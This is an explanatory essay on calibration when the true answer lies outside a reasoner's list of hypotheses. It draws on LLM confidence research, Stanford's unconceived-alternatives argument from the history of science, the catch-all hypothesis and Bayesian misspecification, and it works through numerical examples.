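# Calibration when the right answer is a hypothesis the reasoner never considered

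## What calibration measures, and how a missing hypothesis distorts it

Calibration is how closely a reasoner's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is calibrated at that level if it rains on about seventy of them. The same standard applies to a physician making diagnoses and to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Calibrated confidence lets people decide how much to rely on an answer they cannot check themselves.

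Reasoners often reach their confidence by comparing candidates. A physician may carefully weigh three diagnoses against one another and still be wrong because the patient has a fourth disease. The three diagnoses are the physician's listed hypotheses, meaning the explanations or answers that a reasoner has received or produced and among which it divides its confidence. A reasoner can be calibrated even when the right answer is one it never considered, but explaining why requires some definitions.

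### Calibration and discrimination

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, a method for training language models to report their confidence, give the standard definition. Let p be the confidence attached to an answer, and let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reasoner is calibrated if, for every value of p,

Pr(c = 1 | p) = p.

Real data never contain enough answers at exactly 83% to test this directly, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaged over bins in proportion to the number of answers they hold:

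ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|.

Suppose a model gives a hundred answers at 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another hundred at 60%, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points and 0, so the ECE is 5 points. Binning conventions differ, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable. An underconfident model and an overconfident one can have the same ECE, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also reports overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Across eleven models and six sets of questions, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%.

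Discrimination, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, is separate from calibration. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect ranking.

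A reasoner can be calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and vice versa. As Finlay and colleagues point out, a model that reports its average accuracy as its confidence on every question looks calibrated but doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the reverse in open models from three families, whose confidence separated right from wrong answers well but was badly off numerically. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, is sensitive to both failings, and lower is better.

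Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can be far off on individual cases, because cases with very different true probabilities may share one confidence score. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) show this in *Beyond calibration* and call the resulting error grouping loss. It matters a lot when a hypothesis is missing in some of the cases that share a score but not in others.

### How researchers read a language model's confidence

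*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) surveys 27 methods and sorts them into three families, which differ in how they treat answers outside the list.

Token probabilities come from the model's own output distribution. For an answer of several tokens, researchers may multiply the probabilities together or take their geometric mean. On open questions, different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", split the probability between them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this by giving the model lettered options and reading the probability of each letter. Their largest models were well calibrated in that format, but they noted that the task requires only relative weights among the options given. They also showed the model one proposed answer and read the probability it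 gave to "True" versus "False". Those two options cover every possibility, because "False" includes all rival answers, even those nobody has written down.

According to *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), researchers turned to the other two families partly because companies that sell access to a model do not always expose its token probabilities. The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a percentage, but the meaning of that percentage depends on the question. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for each option of a multiple-choice item and, when the probabilities did not add up to 1, divided each by their total. This leaves no probability for an answer outside the list. A model asked only how likely its own answer is to be correct can in principle reserve some probability for an answer it has not considered.

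The last family measures agreement among repeated answers. The researcher puts the same question to the model n times and takes the most frequent answer's share of the n samples as the confidence. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared agreement with stated percentages in three open models that write out long reasoning before answering. With two samples per mathematics question, agreement had an AUROC of about 0.71 and stated percentages about 0.73. Averaging the two raised it to 0.84, so they carry partly different information. However, neither necessarily reflects an answer the model never produces. For example, agreement is 100% when all ten samples contain the same mistake.

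### Confidence inside a list is conditional on the list

Statisticians argued over this long before language models existed. In an exchange published in 1962, online as Barnard (2015), *The “catch-all” factor*, George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. Leonard Savage replied that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". That entry, the statement that none of the listed hypotheses is true, is now known as the catch-all hypothesis. Savage conceded that the wording of a question can hide this possibility. Asking for the melting point of californium assumes that it has one, when it might pass straight from solid to gas or behave like glass. Dennis Lindley held that a probability over hypotheses is always conditional on there being nothing new. E.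 S. Pearson retorted that statisticians know this when they start but forget it by the time they reach the answer.

The condition is easy to write down. Let t be the probability of the catch-all. Then for any listed hypothesis H,

P(H) = (1 − t) × P(H given that the list contains the truth).

In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) base their account of open-minded probability on this relation, but they decline to give t a definite value. Whether any definite value can be defended is disputed. The value of t doesn't affect comparisons between listed hypotheses, because the factor (1 − t) multiplies every one of them and so cancels from the ratio of any two.

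Their example shows that one hypothesis can be far more probable than another and still be unlikely. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She considers two equally likely hypotheses: a careful kitchen, where 1% of dishes have salmonella, and a careless one, where 20% do. All five tests come back positive. The chance of that is 1 in 10 billion for the careful kitchen and about 3 in 10,000 for the careless one, so the careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable. If these are the only two possibilities, she can be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. Then she realizes that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case all five tests would be positive regardless of the food. If she had given that possibility a probability of just 0.1% at the start, the same results would have raised it to about 86% and left the careless kitchen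 with about 14%. The careless kitchen would still have been more than three million times as probable as the careful one.

The value of t changes with the evidence here. Both listed hypotheses made the results very improbable, which is a reason to suspect that the list omits the correct one.

### A worked example: 90% confidence, 72% accuracy

Suppose a system chooses among listed hypotheses in 1,000 cases and reports 90% confidence each time. When the truth is on the list, the system picks it 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated on those cases. But in 200 cases the truth is not on the list, and the system is always wrong. It is right in 720 of the other 800, so its overall accuracy is 72% and it is overconfident by 18 percentage points.

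An ordinary multiple-choice test would not reveal this, because its author normally makes sure that one option is correct. That fixes t at zero, and the system's ECE on those questions would also be zero.

Suppose the system is also given the 20% rate. It can multiply 90% by 0.8 and report 72%, which makes it calibrated over the 1,000 cases without naming any missing hypothesis. A reasoner can therefore allow for answers it cannot state, provided it has some way of knowing how often they are right. The rate alone does not identify which 200 cases are affected. The table adds an idealised system that can identify them and reports 0% whenever the list is incomplete.

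| What the system reports | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in every case | 18 points | 0.50 | 0.234 |
| 72% in every case | 0 | 0.50 | 0.202 |
| 90% if the list is complete, 0% if not | 0 | 0.86 | 0.072 |

Lowering the stated confidence to 72% fully corrects calibration but does not improve discrimination. The same holds if the system's confidence varies from case to case, because multiplying every figure by 0.8 leaves their order unchanged. In the terms of Perez-Lebel and colleagues, the 72% group has a large grouping loss, because it mixes cases where the answer has a 90% chance of being right with cases where it has no chance. If a user acts only on answers with at least 85% confidence, the uncorrected system leads to 1,000 actions and 280 mistakes, the 72% system to no actions, and the idealised system to 800 actions and 80 mistakes.

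In some settings, a reasoner could learn the rate t from experience. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) starts from the observation that people apparently learn which situations make awareness growth more likely, even though each instance takes them by surprise. Awareness growth means coming to entertain a possibility one had not entertained before. Statisticians also have methods for estimating t from data under certain assumptions. For language models, training can partly account for the rate. Finlay and colleagues have a model state its confidence before it begins to reason, and train that figure towards the share of its attempts at the same question that succeed. An attempt that fails because the right answer never came up counts as a failure, so the stated confidence can reflect missing answers even if no one identifies them as the cause.

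This requires questions with checkable answers and a rate that stays constant. If the system in the example is used in a field where the list is incomplete half the time, it will be right in 45% of cases and still report 72% confidence.

### Four situations that look alike

When a confident answer turns out to be wrong, at least four different things may have happened.

The reasoner may have considered the truth and given it too little weight, which alone can produce a lot of overconfidence. Michael and colleagues' tests included a set of logic problems from the American law-school entrance exam, each with five options, one of them correct. The models averaged 58.6% on these problems and were overconfident. A catch-all would not have helped, because the correct answer was always among the options and t was therefore zero. Overconfidence is not always a sign of missing hypotheses.

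The right answer may also be missing because someone else left it off a supplied list. The reasoner might know the answer and would give it if asked an open question. The omission is the fault of whoever wrote the list, and what matters is whether the reasoner rejects all the options or picks the least bad one.

A reasoner can also miss an answer that it was able to produce, as the food inspector did until she thought of her test strips. Language models often do this too, at least with simple facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia by giving them the original text up to the point where the answer appeared. They then asked about the same facts in differently worded questions, some of which reversed the relation. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33%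 of them when they answered without reasoning first. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but could not be recalled directly.

A very small hint can have a similar effect. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied only the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on which of 16 open models they tested. Because the hint gives away part of the answer, the researchers also compared correct beginnings with incorrect ones of the same answer type that the model had given the same probability. The models continued the correct beginnings more confidently, which suggests that they contained information about the right answer even when they failed to start it on their own.

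Finally, the reasoner may lack the concepts needed to state the truth. A cook who has never heard of microbes cannot list salmonella among the reasons the guests fell ill, and hearing the first syllable of the word would not help. The cook needs what de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, describes as a greater capacity of discernment, the ability to draw a distinction that was not available before. More time or more attempts may well help someone recall a forgotten answer, but they help much less if the person lacks the concept. That person can still reserve some probability for "something else".

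It can be very hard to tell from the outside whether a reasoner forgot an answer or could not have formulated it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three small open models. For 56% of the questions, all the answers were wrong. The researchers then added the true answer to the pool and scored all the candidates with a classifier trained on the model's internal activity. In 9% of the questions, the true answer scored higher than every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once.

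## Evidence from the history of science

Historians know which theories scientists eventually adopted, so they can check whether earlier scientists had considered them. Nobody can do this for a question that is still open. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford used historical cases to argue that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence of their day as well as the ones they believed. If today's scientists are also missing such theories, many of them are overconfident about the most fundamental parts of their subjects.

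### Stanford's argument

The argument is about eliminative inference, in which a scientist lists the competing explanations, finds evidence against all but one, and concludes that the remaining one is true or at least probable. Someone who knows that a letter is in one of three drawers, and finds two of them empty, can safely conclude that it is in the third. In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Ruhmkorff (2011) explains that, for Stanford, reasoners can rely on this kind of inference only if they are reasonably sure they considered all the plausible alternatives before ruling any out. Stanford thinks that scientists often reason by elimination about fundamental matters without meeting this condition.

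Stanford's evidence consists of unconceived alternatives, which are serious scientific theories that nobody had thought of at the time, even though the evidence then available supported them at least as well as the accepted theory. He excludes sceptical fantasies such as an all-powerful deceiver, and he takes a theory's adoption by later scientists as proof that it was serious. Frost-Arnold, in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, gives the example of general relativity, which accounts for all the data Newton had but which nobody thought of until the early twentieth century.

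Stanford's "new induction" uses such cases to argue that present scientists probably fail to conceive of serious alternatives to their theories, as past scientists typically did. The older pessimistic induction is the argument that current theories will probably be abandoned because many successful past theories were. One can reply that current theories are much better than past ones. This reply weakens Stanford's argument less because, as Novick and Scholl explain in *Presume It Not*, theorists may be as limited as ever even if their theories have improved.

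Stanford concludes that scientists should be instrumentalists about the theories affected, using them for prediction and experiment without believing their account of what lies behind the observations. He limits this conclusion to theories in fields where there is good reason to doubt that anyone can list all the plausible alternatives, but he thinks that includes nearly all fundamental theories about things far removed from ordinary perception. In other words, he thinks t, the probability that the list omits the truth, is high in those fields.

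### Darwin, Galton and Weismann on heredity

Stanford's main evidence comes from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. He chose biology because he expected unconceived alternatives to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics.

In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed a theory of heredity, pangenesis. According to this theory, every cell in the body throws off tiny particles, or gemmules, which circulate, multiply by division and collect in the reproductive organs. Parents pass the gemmules to their offspring, where they direct growth. According to Novick and Scholl, the theory explained the facts that Darwin considered most important. In his account, children resemble their parents because they receive their parents' gemmules. Changes that a parent acquires during life could be inherited, as Darwin believed they were, because the altered parts shed gemmules too. Some animals regrow lost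 limbs because gemmules gather at the wound, and traits can skip generations because gemmules can lie dormant.

In Darwin's theory, the parent's body causes the features of the child's body, with gemmules carrying the influence from one to the other. He missed the possibility that parent and child resemble each other because both grew from the same hereditary material. Modern genetics is a theory of this common-cause kind. Darwin did not see that such a theory was a serious contender even when his cousin Francis Galton presented one to him.

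According to Ruhmkorff's summary of Stanford's findings, Galton and the German biologist August Weismann also failed to consider ideas that biologists now accept. Galton did not consider that the effect of one hereditary unit might depend on the others present, or that the hereditary material might direct the building of an organ without turning into the organ itself. Weismann did not conceive of how cells as different as skin and muscle could each contain a full, identical copy of the hereditary information.

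None of the three left a numerical probability, so nobody can calculate how well calibrated they were. Darwin did leave some evidence of how sure he was. In public he called pangenesis a provisional hypothesis, but in a letter to the botanist Joseph Hooker he said he felt sure that, if it was stillborn, it would "at some future time reappear, begotten by some other father".

Darwin's colleagues were more careful. George Henry Lewes, who admired much of Darwin's work, granted that pangenesis tied together more facts than any earlier attempt, but objected that every element was an inference. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino counted four unknowns in the theory, starting with the existence of the gemmules. Novick and Scholl argue that both critics were applying an old standard, the *vera causa* or "true cause" ideal, which requires a scientist to show by some means other than explanatory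 success that a proposed cause exists and can produce the effect. On their account, the biological community did not share Darwin's overconfidence.

They also describe how later biologists met the standard. In the 1910s Calvin Bridges studied an eye-colour gene in fruit flies. When a white-eyed mother mates with a red-eyed father, the daughters normally have red eyes and the sons white, but a few daughters have white eyes and a few sons have red. Bridges proposed that a mother's two X chromosomes sometimes fail to separate, leaving some eggs with two and others with none. Under the microscope, the white-eyed daughters did have two X chromosomes and a Y. They had the same parents as the ordinary flies and differed only in where their X chromosomes came from, so the chromosomes had to be causing the difference in eye colour.

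The work on DNA followed a similar course. In 1944 Oswald Avery's group reported that DNA from a disease-causing strain of bacteria could make a harmless strain grow the same protective capsule, and that the change was heritable. Sceptics suspected that traces of protein were responsible. By 1955 the extracts contained at most 0.02% protein and still produced the change, and an enzyme that destroys DNA stopped them from doing so. One critic then suggested that the DNA was merely protecting an active protein. Novick and Scholl concede that such alternatives never disappear entirely, but the alternatives had become much narrower, and biologists knew how to look for contaminants.

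Experiments of this kind can lower t without anyone having to list every rival theory. It is harder to say how often they do, because Novick and Scholl also rely on a few chosen episodes, and theirs ended in success.

### Believing part of a theory

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, accepts that scientists fail to conceive of later theories, but denies that this leaves them with nothing to believe. His selective realism reserves belief for well-confirmed properties and the relations between them. J. J. Thomson, Robert Millikan, Ernest Rutherford and Niels Bohr had very different theories of the electron, but all believed that it had negative charge. Physicists later abandoned the ether in which Augustin Fresnel thought light waves travelled, but his equations for how much light reflects at the boundary between two materials survived in Maxwell's theory.

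Stanford calls this strategy a pyrrhic victory, because realists who give up so much of past theories can no longer trust most of what present ones say. He also demands a criterion for identifying the trustworthy parts of a theory in advance, since anyone can look back and pick out the parts that survived. Chakravartty proposes believing in the properties that scientists know well enough to manipulate systematically. He adds that the heredity theories did badly by this standard, so a careful realist would not have been very committed to them.

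If every serious theory of the electron, including those nobody has thought of, gives it negative charge, then having missed one of them is no reason to doubt the charge. So a scientist can have 95% confidence in the charge and 30% in the rest of the theory. It is hard, though, to know which claims are safe in this way. Chakravartty's criterion is plausible, but he supports it with examples rather than a count of how often manipulable properties have survived.

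Chakravartty calls the problem of unconceived alternatives a red herring because realists already needed a way to pick out the lasting parts of theories. Magnus (2009) disagrees, arguing that the problem explains why science falls short when it does, which a list of abandoned theories doesn't do.

### Communities and individuals

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith raised a different objection in 2008. Stanford's detailed cases cover three men over about 25 years, and other scientists soon thought of the alternatives those men had missed. A large community working for a long time may find alternatives that any one of its members would overlook.

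Stanford has given two answers. In the book he says that the range of possible theories seems to have no clear boundary, so even a long search would not exhaust it. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015) he adds that modern institutions have made unorthodox theorising harder; the subtitle lists professionalisation, peer review and "Big Science". If he is right, today's scientific community may be worse than Darwin's at coming up with unorthodox theories, even though it is larger.

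Ruhmkorff finds the first answer unsupported. Scientists' failure to notice alternatives when they exist does not show that any exist now, just as people's failure to notice tigers does not show that there are always tigers about. Suppose a field has only five serious theories, and scientists discover them one at a time, each replacing the last. The first four each had an unconceived rival when scientists accepted them, and the fifth has none. A historian who studies only abandoned theories will find an unconceived rival in all four cases, and would also find one in every case if the supply of theories were endless.

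The same record can therefore support opposite conclusions. If serious theories are plentiful, past failures suggest that scientists are still failing. If they are scarce, each failure leaves fewer of them, so the current theory is more likely to be right. Stanford's main cases are especially uninformative here because they are successive theories of the same phenomena. At most one theory in each series can be right by present standards, so Ruhmkorff considers the effective sample size to be one.

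This is not enough to defend realism. Ruhmkorff grants that fully believing a theory seems to require some reason to think that no serious rival is missing, and realists have not given one. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the chance of a missing rival depends on facts such as how a scientific community is organised and how long ago the theory appeared. If so, t would differ between fields and, within a field, fall as a theory ages.

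### Were the missing theories equally well supported?

Stanford's argument also needs the missing theory to have been as well supported as the accepted one. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, recount Magnus's 2006 objection that scientists usually devise a new theory when the old one already faces anomalies. The evidence may not decide between them at first, but further evidence can. Sherrilyn Roush goes further in *Inconceivable support relations*, arguing that on the best-known probabilistic definitions of support, the claim of equal support is either false or inconsistent with the position that anti-realists want to build on it. She thinks scientists should judge each theory on its own evidence.

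These objections weaken Stanford's conclusion more than they weaken the case for caution. Overlooking a hypothesis can make someone overconfident even if that hypothesis is less well supported than the favourite. In the food inspector example, the hypothesis that the strips were contaminated started with a probability of only 0.1%, but leaving it out still made the inspector overconfident.

Buonocore and colleagues also object that many later theories were inconceivable at the earlier date. Einstein's special relativity relied on the idea of a family of equivalent frames of reference, which physicists worked out only in the 1880s, and on measurements of the speed of light in moving water. Newton's contemporaries had neither. It seems unfair to call this a failure of imagination, and Buonocore and colleagues would restrict Stanford's argument to periods when scientists could have conceived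 the new theory. This distinction doesn't matter for calibration, because a person who was 99% sure that Newtonian mechanics was the final truth was overconfident either way. It does affect the remedy, since more brainstorming in 1700 would not have produced relativity.

Scientists have also often been overconfident for reasons unrelated to missing hypotheses. Frost-Arnold points out that Ptolemy explicitly considered a rotating Earth and rejected it. Ptolemy admitted that it fitted the motions of the heavens but thought it conflicted with what people observe on the ground. Eighteenth-century chemists knew the theory that heat is the motion of particles but preferred to treat heat as a substance, partly because heat crosses a vacuum, where there are no particles to move. Daniel Bernoulli published something close to the modern kinetic theory of gases in 1738, about a century before it won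 wide acceptance. In these cases scientists knew of the better idea but gave it too little weight. Other errors came from extrapolation. Physicists had assumed that the familiar relation between a metal's temperature and its electrical resistance held at all temperatures, until Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found in 1911 that mercury abruptly loses its resistance near absolute zero.

A list of famous scientific mistakes overstates the number of unconceived alternatives, because it includes cases where scientists considered the right answer and rejected it. Separating these cases from the others is not always easy. Ptolemy, for example, considered the Earth's rotation but not the physics that would later make sense of it.

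### Does the induction undermine itself?

Mizrahi, in *An Absurd Consequence of Stanford's New Induction over the History of Science*, tries to reduce Stanford's argument to absurdity by applying it to philosophy. Past philosophers typically failed to think of serious objections to their own theories, so present philosophers probably do too. By Stanford's reasoning, nobody should believe a philosophical theory that looks defensible only because nobody has thought of the objections yet. But the view that we should not believe our best scientific theories is itself a philosophical theory, so anyone who accepts the new induction has the same kind of reason not to believe its conclusion.

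Fabio Sterpetti replied that Stanford's argument is a deduction from the realist's own assumptions. Mizrahi answers with passages in which Stanford calls it inductive, and these passages support his reading. The reductio is awkward for someone who firmly believes in anti-realism. It has less force against someone who merely lowers their confidence, because a person can be unsure about both current physics and Stanford's argument, and doubts about the argument are not evidence that physicists' lists of hypotheses are complete.

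Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, drops the induction altogether. He starts from Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating the probability of a hypothesis H on evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not-H) × P(E given not-H)].

The troublesome term is P(E given not-H), the chance of the evidence if H is false. If H is the only theory anyone has thought of, not-H is the catch-all hypothesis. Suppose H starts with a probability of 30%, and the evidence has a 90% chance if H is true. H then rises to about 97% if the evidence has a 1% chance under not-H, rises to about 56% if that chance is 30%, and stays at 30% if it is 90%. The chance under not-H depends on what theories nobody has formulated would have predicted. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Rowbottom quotes, thought it impossible to estimate because one would have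 to "predict the future course of the history of science".

Salmon proposed comparing only the theories people actually have. Rowbottom replies that being the best confirmed of the available theories has no obvious connection with being close to the truth. He asks what entitles a realist to assume that serious alternatives would make little difference, without claiming that any exist today. A few past cases are enough to make the question reasonable. He concludes only that high confidence in a fundamental theory needs a justification, not that the confidence is too high, which is a weaker conclusion than Stanford's and easier to defend.

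Rowbottom also shows that comparisons between listed theories can go wrong if scientists have not worked out what each theory predicts. More than a century after Newton, physicists were still finding new ways to apply his mechanics. A theory can look worse than its rival only because nobody has yet found the right model for it.

### Elimination with a catch-all, and the cathedral problem

How confident could a scientist become if Stanford were right? In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, Ruhmkorff works it out by putting the catch-all on the list. When evidence eliminates one theory, its probability passes to all those that remain, and the catch-all takes its share. If every listed rival falls and nothing counts against the catch-all, the best theory H can reach at most

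P(H) / [P(H) + P(catch-all)].

Suppose the best theory has a probability of 30%, two rivals have 20% each, and a catch-all for theories nobody has thought of has 30%. Eliminating both rivals leaves the best theory and the catch-all at 50% each. According to Stanford, there is probably at least one missing theory as plausible as the best one. The catch-all should therefore have at least as much probability as the best theory, and eliminating rivals cannot raise the best theory above about 50%. If the missing theories were together half as probable as the best one, the limit would be about 67%. With 5% in the catch-all and 30% in the best theory, it would be about 86%.

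The limit holds only as long as no evidence counts against the catch-all, and Ruhmkorff notes that evidence against a theory nobody has stated is hard to find. Discovering one of the missing theories raises a separate question in probability theory about where the new theory's probability should come from.

Evidence against the catch-all might eventually arrive. If the sciences remained stable for centuries while well-funded researchers tried hard to replace their main theories, that would be a reason to think few serious rivals were left. But the scientists who hold those theories now would be long dead by then. Ruhmkorff calls this the cathedral problem, after the masons who began cathedrals they would never see finished, and asks what today's scientists should believe in the meantime.

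An evidentialist holds that scientists should not go beyond their present evidence. If they have no reason to think their list of hypotheses is complete, they should not assign a high probability to its being complete. Ruhmkorff tentatively prefers voluntarism, which allows scientists to be more optimistic or more pessimistic within a range. Part of the case for voluntarism is that some people do better research when they believe their theory is roughly true, and a duty to doubt it might discourage them.

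The rest of the case is that nobody knows where Stanford's argument applies. We can't apply it only where the list of hypotheses looks incomplete, because his own cases show that a list can look complete when it isn't. Even a logically exhaustive list may be too crude to help. Researchers on human origins once chose between evolution in Africa and evolution in several regions, but genetic data led them to replace that choice with a spectrum of theories about how much different populations interbred. Past failures are no clearer a guide, because it is hard to say whether nineteenth-century mistakes about heredity count against modern genetics, which is a very different science, let alone against chemistry.

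Voluntarism may describe what a rational scientist is permitted to believe, but it doesn't make anyone calibrated. If one scientist gives 90% to each of a hundred theories and another gives 30% to each of the same hundred, at most one of them can be calibrated, even if both assignments are permitted. The cathedral problem also rules out the easiest way to learn t, which is to make many judgements and see how they turn out.

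### When failing to find a rival is evidence

Some evidence about missing theories may be available sooner. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) ask whether scientists can gain confidence in a theory from having searched hard for alternatives and found none. They had in mind theories such as string theory, whose distinctive predictions are far beyond the reach of current experiments.

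Let T be the claim that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. Let F be the fact that scientists have found no alternative, Y the number of alternatives that exist, and D the difficulty of the problem, which also reflects the scientists' skill and resources. Dawid and colleagues make five assumptions:

1. For someone who already knows Y, learning F gives no further information about T.
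2. D and Y are independent.
3. Extra alternatives never make it more likely that the search fails, and extra difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Extra alternatives never make T more probable.
5. The reasoner is unsure how many alternatives there are, and for at least two of the possible numbers, the smaller one makes both F and T strictly more probable.

From these it follows that F raises the probability of T. To see why, write y_i for the probability that there are i alternatives, d_j for the probability of difficulty j, t_i for the probability of T given i alternatives, and f_ij for the probability of F given both. Then

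P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = ½ Σ d_j y_i y_k (t_i − t_k)(f_ij − f_kj),

where the sum runs over all j and all pairs i and k. Having fewer alternatives never lowers t or f, so the two brackets never have opposite signs and no term is negative. The fifth assumption makes at least one term positive. The result still holds if there might be infinitely many alternatives, provided that the reasoner isn't certain of it.

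The theorem does not determine how much the probability rises, and the rise can be very small. Suppose there are either no alternatives or ten, with equal probability, and that T has an 80% chance in the first case and a 10% chance in the second, so its probability starts at 45%. If there are ten alternatives, scientists fail to find any 10% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it is hard. A failed search raises the probability of T to about 74% if the problem is known to be easy, but only to about 47% if it is known to be hard. If the two difficulties are equally likely, the probability of T rises to 57%, while the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 63%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that the search may have failed because the problem is hard, and accept that the failure may raise the probability of this explanation more than that of the theory.

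Stanford's cases are useful here because, if scientists often overlook alternatives that exist, a search for them is likely to fail whether or not there are any, and its failure is weak evidence that there are none. The no-alternatives argument is strongest where researchers have a record of finding alternatives when they exist.

Critics have concentrated on the assumptions. Frederik Herzberg, in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014), proved a more general version that does not need difficulty and the number of alternatives to be independent. Tushar Menon objected that the argument makes a significant difference only if one tunes the starting probabilities for the number of alternatives implausibly. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the required values are reasonable in a successful research field. This fits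 the original paper's suggestion that if similar theories in the same research programme have repeatedly made correct predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, and one can carry that estimate over to the new theory.

Particle physicists had reasoned this way about the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their mass. From the 1980s they were confident that experiments would find some version of it, because nothing else seemed able to account for the data, and in 2012 they found a Higgs particle. The example is encouraging, although they were confident in a general principle rather than any particular model. It is also a single success chosen with hindsight, so it has the same weakness as the failures Stanford cites.

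### Why the cases do not give a rate

The historical cases show that unconceived alternatives occur, even in fields where able people had thought hard about the evidence. A scientist who sets t at exactly zero for a new fundamental theory is ignoring these cases, though they do not show what t should be instead.

Calculating how often scientific theories have had rivals that nobody considered requires a total number of theories, and nobody has agreed on one. Twenty documented cases would make a rate of 67% among 30 theories and 2% among 1,000. The total depends on what counts as a separate theory, and on whether to include the many modest claims that scientists accepted and never had to give up. Ruhmkorff observes that current theories are especially difficult to count, because Stanford cannot identify their missing rivals and realists cannot assume that there are none. This leaves out the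 cases that matter most. Mizrahi adds that historical inductions tend to rely on hand-picked examples when they should use random samples. Most of the examples also come from a time when far fewer people worked in science.

A better study might look for features of research that correlate with missed alternatives. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* mentions John Ioannidis, who linked the high rate of refuted findings in medicine to small samples, non-randomised trials and biased publication. A similar study of theories could compare fields by how they fund unorthodox work or by how long their main theories have faced serious challenge. But medical researchers can check a finding by repeating the trial within a few years, while the comparable check on a fundamental theory is the arrival of a better one, which may take a century or never happen.

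## Probability theory and the catch-all hypothesis

A reasoner who has overlooked the right hypothesis can grow more confident in a wrong one with every new piece of evidence. A simple coin example shows how quickly this happens and how much a catch-all hypothesis would help.

### Updating when every listed hypothesis is false

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. A researcher considers only two possibilities, that its bias (its chance of landing heads) is 0.5 or that it is 0.7, and gives each a probability of 50%. In 40 tosses she gets 36 heads. By Bayes's theorem, her odds change by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its chance under the other. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. After 40 tosses the odds are

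1.4^36 × 0.6^4 ≈ 23,600 to 1.

She is now 99.996% confident in a false hypothesis. This is misspecification, meaning that every hypothesis with positive probability is false. More tosses cannot correct it, because Bayes's theorem updates a hypothesis's probability by multiplying it, and the probability of a bias of 0.9 started at zero.

The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, a misspecified Bayesian's probability concentrates on the listed hypothesis closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is relative entropy. If the true chance of heads is p and a hypothesis puts it at q, the relative entropy is

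D = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

D is how far the hypothesis's log likelihood falls below the truth's on an average toss. With natural logarithms, D is 0.116 for a bias of 0.7 and 0.368 for a bias of 0.5. An average toss therefore adds the difference, 0.252, to the log odds in favour of 0.7. Forty tosses add about 10.07, multiplying the odds by about 23,600. The odds keep growing exponentially as she keeps tossing.

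She has picked the better of her two hypotheses. But from now on she will forecast heads at about 70%, and heads will come up 90% of the time. More data will not close that 20-point gap. Her overconfidence about the bias makes her underconfident about heads.

If two listed hypotheses are equally far from the truth, the reasoner's confidence never settles. Suppose the coin is fair and the only probabilities of heads she lists are 0.25 and 0.75. Each head triples the odds for 0.75, and each tail cuts them to a third. If 100 tosses give 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds for 0.75 grow by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000, even though 0.75 is no closer to the truth than 0.25. More than a third of all sequences of 100 tosses are at least this unbalanced in either direction. A later run of tails could make her just as sure of 0.25.

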